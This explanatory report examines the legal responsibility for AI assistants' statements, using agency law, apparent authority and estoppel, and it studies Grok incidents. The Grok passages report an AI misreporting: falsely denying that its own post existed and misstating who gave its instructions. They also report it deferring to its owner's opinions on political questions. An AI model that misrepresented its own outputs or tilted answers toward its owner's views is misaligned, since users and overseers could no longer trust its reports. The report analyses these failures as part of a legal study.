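# When an AI assistant speaks as its developer or owner, who is responsible

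## The parties behind an AI assistant and the law of speaking for another

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Companies use assistants to serve customers, sell goods and publish answers under their own brands, and private users have them write messages and shop. When an assistant's words cost somebody money or harm a reputation, judges have to connect those words to a person or a company, because a program cannot pay compensation or appear in court. Most of the rules they use are older than computers and come from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others, and from the law on false statements.

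Three incidents show the range of cases. In July 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a question about Musk in the first person, as if Musk were writing, according to Spitfire News in *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer about a refund rule that the airline did not have, which led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a shopping bot bought its user a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

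### Who stands behind a reply

When a furniture shop puts an AI chatbot on its website, the company that trained the underlying model, such as OpenAI or Google, is the developer. The shop is the deployer, the business that offers the assistant to the public. A customer who types "Can I send the sofa back after 60 days?" is the user. She is also the third party, the outsider who deals with the shop and may rely on the answer. If the chatbot replies that she has 90 days when the shop's limit is 30, that reply involves all four roles, and the customer holds two of them. If she was asking for her father, and he then pays for the sofa, he is the third party instead, and four separate persons have a stake in the reply.

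The owner is the person who controls the company behind an assistant, as Musk controlled xAI in 2025. The owner has no part in the sofa case but matters when an assistant speaks under the owner's name.

One company can be both developer and deployer, as xAI was when it trained Grok and offered it to the public. More often the chain is longer, because a supplier builds the chatbot on the developer's model and rents it to the shop. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, wrote its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* with such chains in mind. According to its guide to the law, earlier texts assumed that businesses program or operate their own systems, or have someone do it for them. Businesses now also use systems that outsiders run and that they have little control over.

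A personal agent is an AI system that writes, buys or negotiates with others for one user. Here the user is the one represented, and the shop that sells the eggs is the third party. The company that supplies the agent can still influence its choices. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive one because its supplier has a deal with that seller.

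### What each company controls

The developer makes the model, and Riedl and Desai describe how. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of documents. In alignment training, which follows, the developer trains the model further on sample prompts with preferred answers, then uses a second program to score the model's outputs and make badly scored ones less likely. The furniture shop usually takes no part in this training.

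The shop does control the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A short one might read: "You are Sofia, the friendly assistant of Oak & Son. Customers have 30 days to return goods." The first sentence sets up a persona, which is the name, voice and character the assistant adopts. The rest supplies facts and limits.

Small changes to a system prompt can substantially change an assistant's replies. In July 2025 xAI investigated offensive replies from Grok by removing instructions and testing the effect, and traced the behavior to a few lines. One was an instruction to reply "just like a human," according to xAI's account as reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models.

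A model built to produce likely text will sometimes state something false as if it were fact, which engineers call a hallucination. "You have 90 days" is a likely sentence in a furniture shop's reply, whether or not this shop allows it. A false reply can also come from the shop's own mistake, since it may have pasted last year's policy into the system prompt. Someone who sees only the reply cannot tell which of the two happened.

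### Principal, agent and actual authority

Agency law lets one person, the agent, act for another, the principal, with legal effect. The *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (American Law Institute, 2006), a summary of American case law that courts often cite, defines agency as a relationship of trust. It arises when the principal shows agreement to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) emphasizes that an agent can create legal relations between the principal and third parties.

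Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a teaching text, introduces the subject through a shop owner who can no longer run the business alone. The example raises the questions of whether new staff can make contracts in the owner's name and, if so, what stops them from giving too much away.

Say the owner hires Ben and tells him to sell at the marked price and to give regular customers up to 10 percent off. This gives Ben actual authority, which is power the principal has given the agent. Lawyers call it express because she put it into words. She never mentioned wrapping glassware or taking card payments, but Ben can reasonably assume she wants him to do both, so he has implied authority to do them. When he sells a regular customer a lamp at 10 percent off, the contract is between the customer and the owner.

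If Ben gives 40 percent off, he exceeds his actual authority and breaches a duty to the owner. The customer can still hold the owner to that price if Ben had apparent authority, meaning that the owner led the customer to reasonably believe he could offer the discount.

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants it done. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on overnight mail. Choosing a $95 service over a $75 one is probably fine if the cheaper carrier has been unreliable lately. Spending $150 is not, and the agent may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

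A chatbot fits this scheme badly. It cannot legally consent to work for the shop, and it does not have $50. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as the equivalent of a human agent, because the threat of penalties helps keep human agents in line. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Programs are often called agents, but that does not make them agents in the sense that Ben is one. Computer scientists call a system an agent when it acts on its surroundings in pursuit of an objective, and American statutes on electronic commerce call programs "electronic agents."

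American courts will probably still borrow the agency rules. The law firm FKKS expects them to ask whether the person or company that deployed a system authorized what it did, though it calls the question unsettled. A command, a setting or a permission switch would be evidence of express authority, and a habit of letting the system handle a certain kind of task would be evidence of implied authority. If the firm is right, the sofa shop's system prompt matters because its line about 30 days puts a promise of 90 outside the chatbot's actual authority, much as Ben's 40 percent was outside his.

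That would give the shop one of the two standard defenses. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals trying to escape liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

### Speaking for someone and speaking as someone

When Ben tells a customer "we can give you 10 percent off," he speaks for the owner. The customer can see that Ben is a representative and can ask him or the owner whether he is allowed to offer the discount. If Ben writes to a supplier from the owner's email account and signs with her name, he speaks as her. The supplier believes the owner wrote the message and doesn't know there is a representative whose authority might need checking. The owner also has a grievance, because Ben has used her identity.

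A persona does not by itself cross this line. The chatbot "Sofia" speaks for Oak & Son, and it takes no one's identity unless the name refers to a particular living person.

English judges worked out the distinction in cases on forged signatures. In the King's Bench's *Greenwood v. Martins Bank* (1930), a wife had signed her husband's name on 44 checks worth £410. The bank argued that he had ratified the signatures, meaning that he had approved them afterward though he had not authorized them at the time. The Court of Appeal rejected this because a person can ratify only what somebody claimed to do as that person's agent, and a forger does not claim to be anybody's agent. The husband still lost, because he had known for about eight months and kept quiet, and by the time he told the bank, his wife was dead and the bank could no longer sue her. The judges therefore barred him from denying the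 signatures, a rule known as estoppel. The section on signatures in the *Bills of Exchange Act, 1882*, in the Irish Statute Book, similarly leaves room to ratify an unauthorized signature, but only one "not amounting to a forgery."

The Supreme Court of California reached the opposite result in *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972). A husband had forged his wife's name on a $75,000 note to finance a supermarket. She found out within days, took part in the business and objected only three years later, after both the business and the marriage had failed. The court held that she had ratified the forgery, and it quoted an earlier Restatement for the view that a person can also ratify an impersonator's act. Whether someone can later approve words spoken *as* them therefore depends on where the dispute arises.

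Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, considered an online version of the problem in *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011). A man had used his fiancée's eBay account without her knowledge to offer the complete furnishings of a bar. The listing came down early, and the highest bidder sued her. The judges accepted that bidders would take the account holder for the seller, even though the listing gave the man's email address and phone number. They applied the agency rules by analogy, although he had never meant to represent her. His offer could therefore bind her if she had authorized it or approved it later. It could also bind her if the bidder was entitled to assume that she approved, and she either had knowingly tolerated such conduct or could have noticed and prevented it. None of these conditions was met, so there was no contract.

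These rulings are the closest precedents for an assistant that answers as its owner, but the resemblance is limited. Each involved a human impostor whom the victim could in principle pursue. When the impostor is a program, the victim can pursue only the companies that built and ran it, and the person impersonated may control one of them.

### Whose words, and what follows from them

Press reports often conflate two legal questions. The first, attribution, is whose words these are. The second is what the speaker owes as a result. Scholars can blur the two as well. Riedl and Desai write that the chatbot in the Air Canada incident "authorized a lower airfare," which sounds like a binding deal, but the tribunal awarded damages for a careless misstatement.

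UNCITRAL deliberately separates attribution from its legal consequences, which it leaves to other law. Under its model law, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. To identify that person, a judge would consider factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected outcome is not enough to defeat attribution. A model law has no force until a state enacts it, but existing statutes make the same separation. Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature*, a record is attributable to a person if it was the act of that person or their electronic agent. The record's effect then depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and other law.

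Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FKKS.

A claimant who wants to enforce a contract must show an offer and an acceptance, each attributable to the party it is supposed to bind. Nobody at the company needs to have read the offer. Under Ohio's statute, as reproduced by Trellis, a contract can arise between a program and an individual, or between two programs whose output no human has reviewed. The rule is part of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. A contract claim is attractive because the claimant can recover the full value of the bargain. The German bidder, for example, had offered €1,000 for the furnishings and sued for €32,820,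 his estimate of their value minus his bid.

A person can recover damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which they reasonably relied, without a contract or even a promise. The Civil Resolution Tribunal listed what the claimant must prove: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The damages are meant to put claimants in the position they would have been in without the statement, so they can be much less than the value of a bargain.

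An order to stop governs future conduct, so the claimant need not have believed a statement or lost money by believing it, but must have a legal right that the conduct infringes or threatens. In March 2026, FKKS reports, a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, finding that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that the agent had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's authorization. The case has since gone to the Ninth Circuit. That dispute was about access, not speech, but a person whose name an assistant has used without permission may well want the same kind of order, since often nobody has bought anything and there is no contract to enforce.

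The two questions are connected, because the test for attribution can change with the remedy. In 2009 the Bundesgerichtshof held that an eBay member who stores login details carelessly can be liable when a spouse uses the account to infringe trademarks or copyright. In the later bar-furnishings case, it held that the same carelessness did not bind the account holder to a contract. It reasoned that rights such as copyright take priority over the infringer's interests, whereas the other party to a contract must show that their trust deserves more protection than the account holder's interests.

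## How an assistant comes to speak as its owner

When an assistant uses "I" to refer to its owner, the cause can lie in its training text, the system prompt, a web page it has just retrieved or the user's question. Different people control each of these, whereas in the forged-signature cases one person did the writing.

### Where the identity comes from

A model fresh from pretraining has no name and continues whatever text it receives in the voice of that text. If it receives the start of an interview with Elon Musk, it will probably write Musk's next answer, with "I" meaning Musk. Developers use the same ability to make an assistant, because a conversation between a user and a helpful program is another kind of document the model can continue. The model can still write in other voices after the developer has chosen one for the assistant.

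Pretraining can also lead a model to name the wrong maker, because the web holds many conversations in which other companies' chatbots say who built them. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article by Czopek (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that Grok learned partly from posts on X, Musk's social network. Musk posts there himself, so Grok's training text probably included a good deal of his first-person writing.

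Alignment training then gives the model a character to speak as by default. *Alignment*, a page by Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists developing an "ideal persona" for Claude among the team's tasks. A developer can train the model on conversations in which the assistant correctly names itself and its maker. The model will then usually do the same when a question resembles those samples, but no set of samples covers every question.

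An owner can take part directly in training. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true," to use in training Grok. Czopek reports that the suggestions included claims that secondhand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man.

The system prompt states the identity again at the start of each conversation. Grok 4's contained the sentence "You are Grok 4 built by xAI." The furniture shop's "You are Sofia" doesn't settle what happens when a customer asks whether Sofia is a real person. In most text about someone called Sofia who works in a furniture shop, the answer would be yes, so a deployer who wants a truthful reply is safer spelling it out. (Disclosure laws in some places now bear on that answer.)

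Sometimes the developer has no say over the system prompt. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has made the weights of its main model (the numbers that training produced) public, so anyone can run it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) points out that whoever hosts the model can choose its system prompt.

Many assistants also search the web before they answer. The software places the search results in the same text as the system prompt and the question, and the model continues from all of it. xAI described one resulting failure in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). When users asked Grok 4 "What is your surname?", it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler." The meme stemmed from antisemitic posts in which an earlier version of Grok had used that name the week before.

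The user's wording matters because "you" can mean either a company or its assistant. A customer who types "Do you deliver on Sundays?" means the shop, while someone who types "Do you like this color?" presumably means the chatbot. A model can interpret the word either way, and if it takes "you" to mean the company, it will look for the company's opinion.

### The reply about Musk and Epstein

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging its account in a post, and it answers in public. Early on Sunday, July 6, 2025, a user asked whether there was evidence that Musk had interacted with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok replied that limited evidence existed and continued: "I visited Epstein's NYC home once briefly." Grok wrote that the visit took place in the early 2010s with "my ex-wife," lasted about 30 minutes and was made out of curiosity. It also claimed, still in the first person, to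 have seen nothing inappropriate and to have declined invitations to Epstein's island.

The post spread quickly. Grok posted a follow-up apologizing for "the slip" and identifying itself as xAI's assistant, "not Elon." The original post disappeared from X almost a day after it appeared. Grok then posted replies denying that it had ever existed, which contradicted the earlier apology. One reply read, "The screenshot is fake," and another, "I don't respond in first person as Elon." Kat Tenbarge, the journalist who writes Spitfire News, had a screen recording of the original post.

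That recording is good evidence that Grok published the reply, but it cannot show why Grok wrote as Musk or who removed the post. xAI does not appear to have explained either. The company did explain two other failures that month, but one explanation concerns Grok's antisemitic posts on July 8, two days after the reply, and the other concerns Grok 4, which did not replace Grok 3 until July 9.

Retrieval is a plausible cause. The reply reads like a statement by Musk defending himself. If Grok's search returned such a statement, the model could have reused the wording without changing "I" to "he." This is an inference from the style of the reply, since nobody outside xAI has seen what Grok retrieved.

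The system prompt is another possible cause. xAI had changed it over the same holiday weekend. The new lines reported by Czopek instructed Grok to assume that the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but neither instruction is obviously connected to writing as Musk. The lines that xAI later blamed for the July 8 posts would better explain it. They included the instruction to reply like a human and, according to the account reproduced by Willison, one to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect it. It is unclear whether these lines were in force on July 6. Outsiders cannot use the prompt history xAI published to find out, because Willison found that another of the blamed lines, about not being afraid to offend people, had never appeared in it.

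The denials are easier to explain, because a language model does not automatically have access to its earlier posts. Unless the software supplies the earlier post, the model has only the user's message and a general description of Grok to work from, so it is likely to write "I don't respond in first person as Elon". A search of X probably would not have found the post once it was gone.

In Spitfire News, Tenbarge accepted that a program without intentions cannot lie, but she saw a highly visible attempt to distort reality and warned that the people behind such products could use them to rewrite history. Nothing she reported shows that anyone at xAI ordered the denials. The first reply had attributed words to Musk that he did not say, but the denials did a different kind of harm by implying that people sharing a genuine screenshot had shared a forgery. A Hamburg court has since ruled on whether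 xAI is responsible for a false statement Grok made about someone else.

### Grok as a source on xAI

People often ask an assistant why it behaved as it did, and journalists then quote the answer. Grok's record in 2025 shows that such answers are unreliable, though some of Grok's were right.

In February, X users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation. Its answer included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump did. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed the substance of the answer, according to Czopek. He wrote that an employee had added the instruction thinking it would help, that xAI had reversed the change after users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

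In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. According to the Future of Life Institute, its replies stated that it had been "instructed by my creators" to accept the claim as real. xAI again confirmed a change to the prompt, but called it an unauthorized modification. If xAI's account is correct, Grok did have an instruction, but its replies were wrong about who was responsible for it. A model can repeat what its system prompt contains because the prompt is part of the text it is continuing, but nothing in that text shows whether the employee who typed a line had permission.

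Grok also made statements about xAI that a prompt was unlikely to contain. In June, when a user asked what xAI would change in the next version, Grok predicted that the company would cut back content "perceived as overly progressive." On July 8, after the antisemitic posts, Grok's account described them as an error by an earlier version of the model. About an hour later, it said xAI had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X." Czopek writes that xAI did not respond when PolitiFact asked what it was doing about hate speech.

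That last post reads like a company announcement, and followers of the account could not tell whether xAI's staff wrote it or the model generated it. This could matter legally, because a company that lets official news appear under its assistant's name gives the public a reason to treat the assistant's later statements about the company as official too.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it looked up the views of its owner, Musk, before answering some political questions. In these cases it still answered as Grok, not as Musk.

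Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes working notes before its final answer. xAI let users read a version of these notes. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard asked it, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." While it worked, a caption appeared reading "Considering Elon Musk's views", according to Gizmodo.

Willison (2025) describes in *Grok* how he repeated the test with his own account and saw the behavior on his first attempt. The model first wrote in its notes that Grok has no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for posts from Musk's account containing "Israel," "Palestine," "Hamas" or "Gaza." In one note, it explained that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence."

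| Test | Wording | What Grok 4 consulted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard, reported by Gizmodo | "Who do you support" | 29 posts by Musk and 35 web pages | Israel |
| Willison | "Who do you support" | 19 posts and 10 web pages, found by searching for Musk's views | Israel |
| An X user, reported by Willison | "Who do you support" | Grok's own earlier statements and 40 web pages | Palestine |
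| Willison, reworded | "Who should one support" | Three web searches and two searches of X | A long reply with a table of arguments |

These are single runs, and the same question can produce different results each time, so they don't show how often the behavior occurs. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, which includes tests by the news agency AFP, reports that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases. It did cite him on the New York mayoral election. After studying polls, it noted that the candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, "could conflict with Elon's vision." The pattern also appeared with abortion and immigration but not with a question about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

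The searches are well documented. Several people saw them independently, and the system actually ran the queries. The notes around the queries are weaker evidence, because they are more text from the same model and may not describe what caused the search. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one such note: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered." This shows that the model connected its maker with Musk's opinions, but not that anyone at xAI told it to.

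Willison looked for such an instruction by asking Grok for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool, but neither mentioned Musk. The prompt told Grok to gather sources representing all sides of a controversy. It also allowed the model to reveal its instructions to users who asked, which made a hidden line about Musk less likely. Willison's "best guess" was that the model connected xAI having built it with Musk owning xAI, and so treated Musk's views as a guide when a user asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

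His reworded question supports the guess, because "Who should one support" does not ask for Grok's opinion, and the model consulted a range of sources instead. The X user's result also fits, since the model looked for earlier statements by Grok, which is another way to find out what "you" think. The computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested at the time that the model had instead taken the question to be about whom xAI's leadership supports. Both explanations predict much the same searches, so the published tests cannot show which is right.

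Training could explain the behavior even if nothing in the prompt does. xAI could have rewarded agreement with Musk during alignment training, on purpose or by accident. The company's first response suggests that the problem was in the model. The Decoder reports that xAI, in a comment in the updated prompt on July 13, said that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI," and promised to fix the underlying model.

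Two days later xAI gave a cause. It said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that since it was Grok 4 by xAI, it should find out what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company." This closely matches Willison's guess. Only xAI could inspect the training, but it also had an interest in the answer. In its statement, xAI did not say how often the searches happened or how training had produced the habit.

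xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI." The company had promised a change to the model, and this was a change to the instructions. A line of text can work well, but it depends on the model following it each time, and anyone who edits the prompt can take it out.

A user who saw only the word "Israel" could not have known that Musk's posts had shaped it. Readers of the Epstein reply could at least tell from its pronouns that it was speaking as Musk. In the later case Musk's identity was never in question, and the possible complaint is that xAI advertised a "truth-seeking" assistant but supplied one that sometimes checked its owner's posts before answering.

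### What developers have put in writing

xAI's written rules on identity consist mainly of its prompts. After the May incident it promised to publish them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees changing them without review, Czopek reports. xAI describes the resulting collection as covering both the Grok chat assistant and the Grok account on X. In July 2025 staff were still updating it by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. Until that happens, a claimant who wants to prove what Grok's instructions were on a given day cannot safely rely on the public copy.

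OpenAI has a much longer document, the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version, dated October 29, 2026, as organized around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and another is honesty and transparency. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new text calls the model "GPT" where earlier versions had "the assistant." The new term names OpenAI's product, whatever the deployer calls it, rather than a role that any deployer's chatbot could fill.

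The Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds on its models, which this report calls a deployer. Under the February 2025 version, developers' instructions took priority over users', and even hints from the context could override the lowest level, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate sets aside the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Instructions at the top, or "root," level can come only from the Spec itself.

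Under this structure, a furniture shop can call its chatbot Sofia and make it cheerful. The shop has less freedom to make the chatbot mislead customers, because honesty is one of the five values, though most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

One new passage comes close to addressing the problem of invented commitments. OpenAI wants the model to consider what users would want on reflection, but not to treat a prediction about them "as a decision the user has already made." According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, the same approach should apply to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. Suppose the sofa shop's chatbot has good reason to predict that the manager would accept a return on day 31. On a natural reading of the passage, it may tell the customer to ask the manager, but it may not say that the shop has agreed. Grok 4 made a similar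 leap from Musk's posts to its own answer, although that prediction was about an opinion and bound nobody.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI also committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Such a commitment would rule out instructions like the one that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025.

Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action. OpenAI probably widened this gap in its October revision, when it removed passages on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Either method can fail to prevent impersonation. A rule against speaking as the owner works only if its author thought of the case,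 and a model with good character may still be unsure whether "you" in a question means the company.

Models do not follow these documents perfectly. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In OpenAI's own compliance tests on earlier versions, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Among older models, those that reason before answering, such as o3, had done clearly better than those that do not, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement is to be expected because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. The score covers the whole Spec, so a model could score well and still get its own identity wrong. In a dispute, a rulebook of this kind is good evidence of what the developer wanted its model to do, just as a system prompt is good evidence of what the deployer wanted.

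## When a chatbot's promise binds the company

Suppose the Oak & Son customer buys the sofa because the chatbot told her she could return it within 90 days. On day 60 she asks for her money back, and the manager points to the 30-day limit. That limit was in the system prompt, so the chatbot had nothing like actual authority to offer more. To hold the shop to 90 days, she has to rely on what the shop led her to believe.

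### Apparent authority, element by element

The rule she needs is § 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which the American Law Institute defines apparent authority as the ability of an agent "or other actor" to change the principal's legal position toward third parties. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority and the belief "is traceable to the principal's manifestations." Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out that this test looks at the third party's belief, while the test for actual authority looks at the agent's. A limit that only Ben has heard therefore does not protect the shop from his customers, and a limit that appears only in a system prompt should not either.

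A manifestation can consist of words or conduct, and the shop has supplied both. It put the chat window on its own website, gave it a name and a logo, and perhaps invited customers to ask Sofia about delivery and returns. In *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, the lawyers Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024) discuss a link that reads "Chat with our Customer Smart Assistant to get your questions answered." They think such a link might justify customers in treating the chatbot as the company's approved way of giving accurate answers. Giving someone a job has long had a similar effect, so a customer who finds Ben behind the counter can assume that he may do what sales staff normally do.

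The customer must trace her belief to something the shop did. Under *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, the relationship "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent." Ben cannot make himself the manager by telling customers he is. If Sofia writes "I am authorized to give you 90 days," that sentence adds nothing to the customer's case, so the customer has to point to the chat window and the invitation instead. She does not have to show that the shop meant to mislead her, because the instruction also covers a principal who causes the belief unintentionally.

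Most disputes will probably be about whether the customer's belief was reasonable. Ninety days is an ordinary return period for furniture, and the shop had invited questions about returns. If the chatbot had offered a free replacement sofa every year for life, a sensible customer would have asked a human. A returns page with "30 days" at the top would hurt her case more if she had just read it than if she had never opened it. Hinojosa's short commentary, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that a customer who finds a chatbot and a web page in conflict cannot know which is right. The subject of the promise can matter as much as its size. Helms and colleagues suggest that a chatbot presented as an order tracker may have no apparent authority to change shipping prices.

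Whether she must also have acted on her belief depends on which version of the rule a court uses. The definition in § 2.03 requires a reasonable belief but not reliance. The Ninth Circuit requires the claimant to have relied on the principal's conduct to their detriment, and *Law at the Speed of AI*, which uses the term "ostensible authority," also includes reasonable reliance. The sofa buyer can satisfy either version because she bought the sofa after reading the promise. A customer who asked about returns only after paying would have more trouble showing reliance.

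### Why a program cannot be an agent

All of this assumes that a chatbot can have apparent authority, but under a comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement, inanimate objects and nonhuman animals cannot be agents or principals at common law. Helms and colleagues reason that a chatbot lacks personhood because it is neither a human being nor a company, so it cannot make a contract for itself or as somebody's agent. Riedl and Desai also point to the lack of consent.

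The consent argument is weak against a claim of apparent authority. Section 2.03 covers any "other actor," and the Ninth Circuit's instruction applies even if the principal never gave the supposed agent any authority. If Oak & Son let Ben's brother stand behind the counter and take deposits, a customer could hold the shop to those sales even if the brother had never agreed to work there. The personhood argument is harder to avoid because the brother, unlike a chatbot, is a person.

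Scholars disagree about how much this matters. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an "apparent consensus" that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, but also cites writers who challenge the Restatement or would treat such systems as "constructive agents." It cites others who oppose using agency law here, such as the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that it "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected actions by algorithms. The article suggests a compromise in which agency is a matter of degree and the case for using its rules grows with a system's autonomy. This would be awkward for the sofa buyer, who would have to find out how autonomous Sofia is before she knew which rules applied.

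### The dog that fetches beer

The comment that excludes programs also provides a way to hold their owners responsible. An animal or object can be a person's "instrumentality," with legal consequences for that person. In the Restatement's illustration, as Helms and colleagues retell it, an owner trains a dog named Fidelis to fetch beer from a shopkeeper, who bills the owner. Later the dog starts making trips that the owner has not ordered. Whatever the dog's intent or authority, the owner must pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper "had no notice" that anything had changed.

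The comment applies the same reasoning to software. If a program malfunctions, "even in ways unanticipated by its designer or user," the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument. An invented return period looks like such a malfunction. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), which is about the bots that AI companies use to gather content, also classes bots as tools because they cannot consent. It adds that the outcome would be the same if the law recognized bots as agents, because their acts would bind the deployer as principal.

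The comparison with the dog is imperfect because Fidelis did one thing, on terms the owner and the shopkeeper had already settled, whereas a chatbot can generate a sentence about anything. Calling Sofia the shop's instrument doesn't specify what she is an instrument for. Helms and colleagues would ask whether customers reasonably understand the chatbot to be an authorized instrument for the purpose in question, a test they acknowledge closely resembles apparent authority. Their clearest case is a system built solely to negotiate contracts, like the one the British firm Luminance is developing. Such a system would very likely bind its deployer even when it malfunctioned. They answer "Maybe" to the question of whether a car dealership's support chatbot could sell a car at the sticker price.

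Under both theories, the question is therefore much the same: what did the shop lead customers to expect? But the theories differ on a chatbot's statements about its own authority. If Sofia is like an agent, her claim that she may grant 90 days does not give her that authority, because the shop did not make the claim. If she is an instrument, the words in the chat window are the shop's own, like a sign on the door, so the shop itself has announced that she may grant 90 days. The shop can then no longer rely on the rule that agents cannot create their own authority, and has to argue that no reasonable customer would have believed the announcement. The instrument theory is therefore better for a claimant with little evidence beyond the transcript.

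Hinojosa, by contrast, would apply apparent authority to chatbots directly. Her argument is mainly about incentives. Businesses choose to use chatbots and can monitor them, while customers cannot tell an authorized promise from an unauthorized one. If businesses could disown their chatbots' promises, she argues, they would have a reason to install cheap, unreliable systems. She answers the objection that liability will slow the adoption of new technology by saying that it will lead firms to improve accuracy and set clearer limits. She maintains that existing doctrine covers chatbots without treating AI as a legal person. But she does not discuss § 1.04, and a court that follows the Restatement would have to borrow the apparent-authority test by analogy, as Helms and colleagues do.

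Engineers could reduce the problem. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable record of who has authorized an AI system, for what, and under which conditions. Outsiders could then check the system's authority and would have less need to infer it from appearances. The sofa shop could provide some of the same information by stating next to the chat window what Sofia may agree to.

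### Estoppel

Greenwood could not deny his wife's forgeries because he had kept quiet about them for too long. In American agency law, § 2.05 of the Restatement applies a version of estoppel when the principal has made no manifestation of authority. According to Open Casebook's *Estoppel* (2024), a principal is liable if it intentionally or carelessly caused a third party to believe the agent had authority, or if it knew of the mistaken belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. In either case, the third party must have changed position because of the belief, for example by paying.

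Liability for doing nothing could matter a good deal with chatbots, because the deployer can keep a transcript of every conversation. Say the manager of Oak & Son reads in March that Sofia is offering 90 days and leaves the chatbot running unchanged. A customer who buys a sofa in April on the strength of that offer has a much better case than one who bought in February. (The manager's silence may also count as approval of the earlier promises, which is a matter of ratification.)

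Promissory estoppel is a separate doctrine that concerns promises rather than authority. According to Helms and colleagues, if a company makes an express promise that it should expect someone to act on, and the person does act on it, a court will probably enforce the promise as far as justice requires. The customer does not need a contract, but the promise must be the company's, so she first has to connect the chatbot's words to the company.

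Often there is a contract anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer's order-tracking chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for free international shipping. A customer who then orders something has arguably paid for that promise along with the goods. In another example, a user of a stock-trading app asks whether the company will reverse a losing trade and restore the money, and "BrokerBot" answers "Certainly!" The user could argue that the company made this promise in exchange for trading on the app. The company could answer that the question was hypothetical and the reply too vague to be a contract term.

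### UETA and E-SIGN

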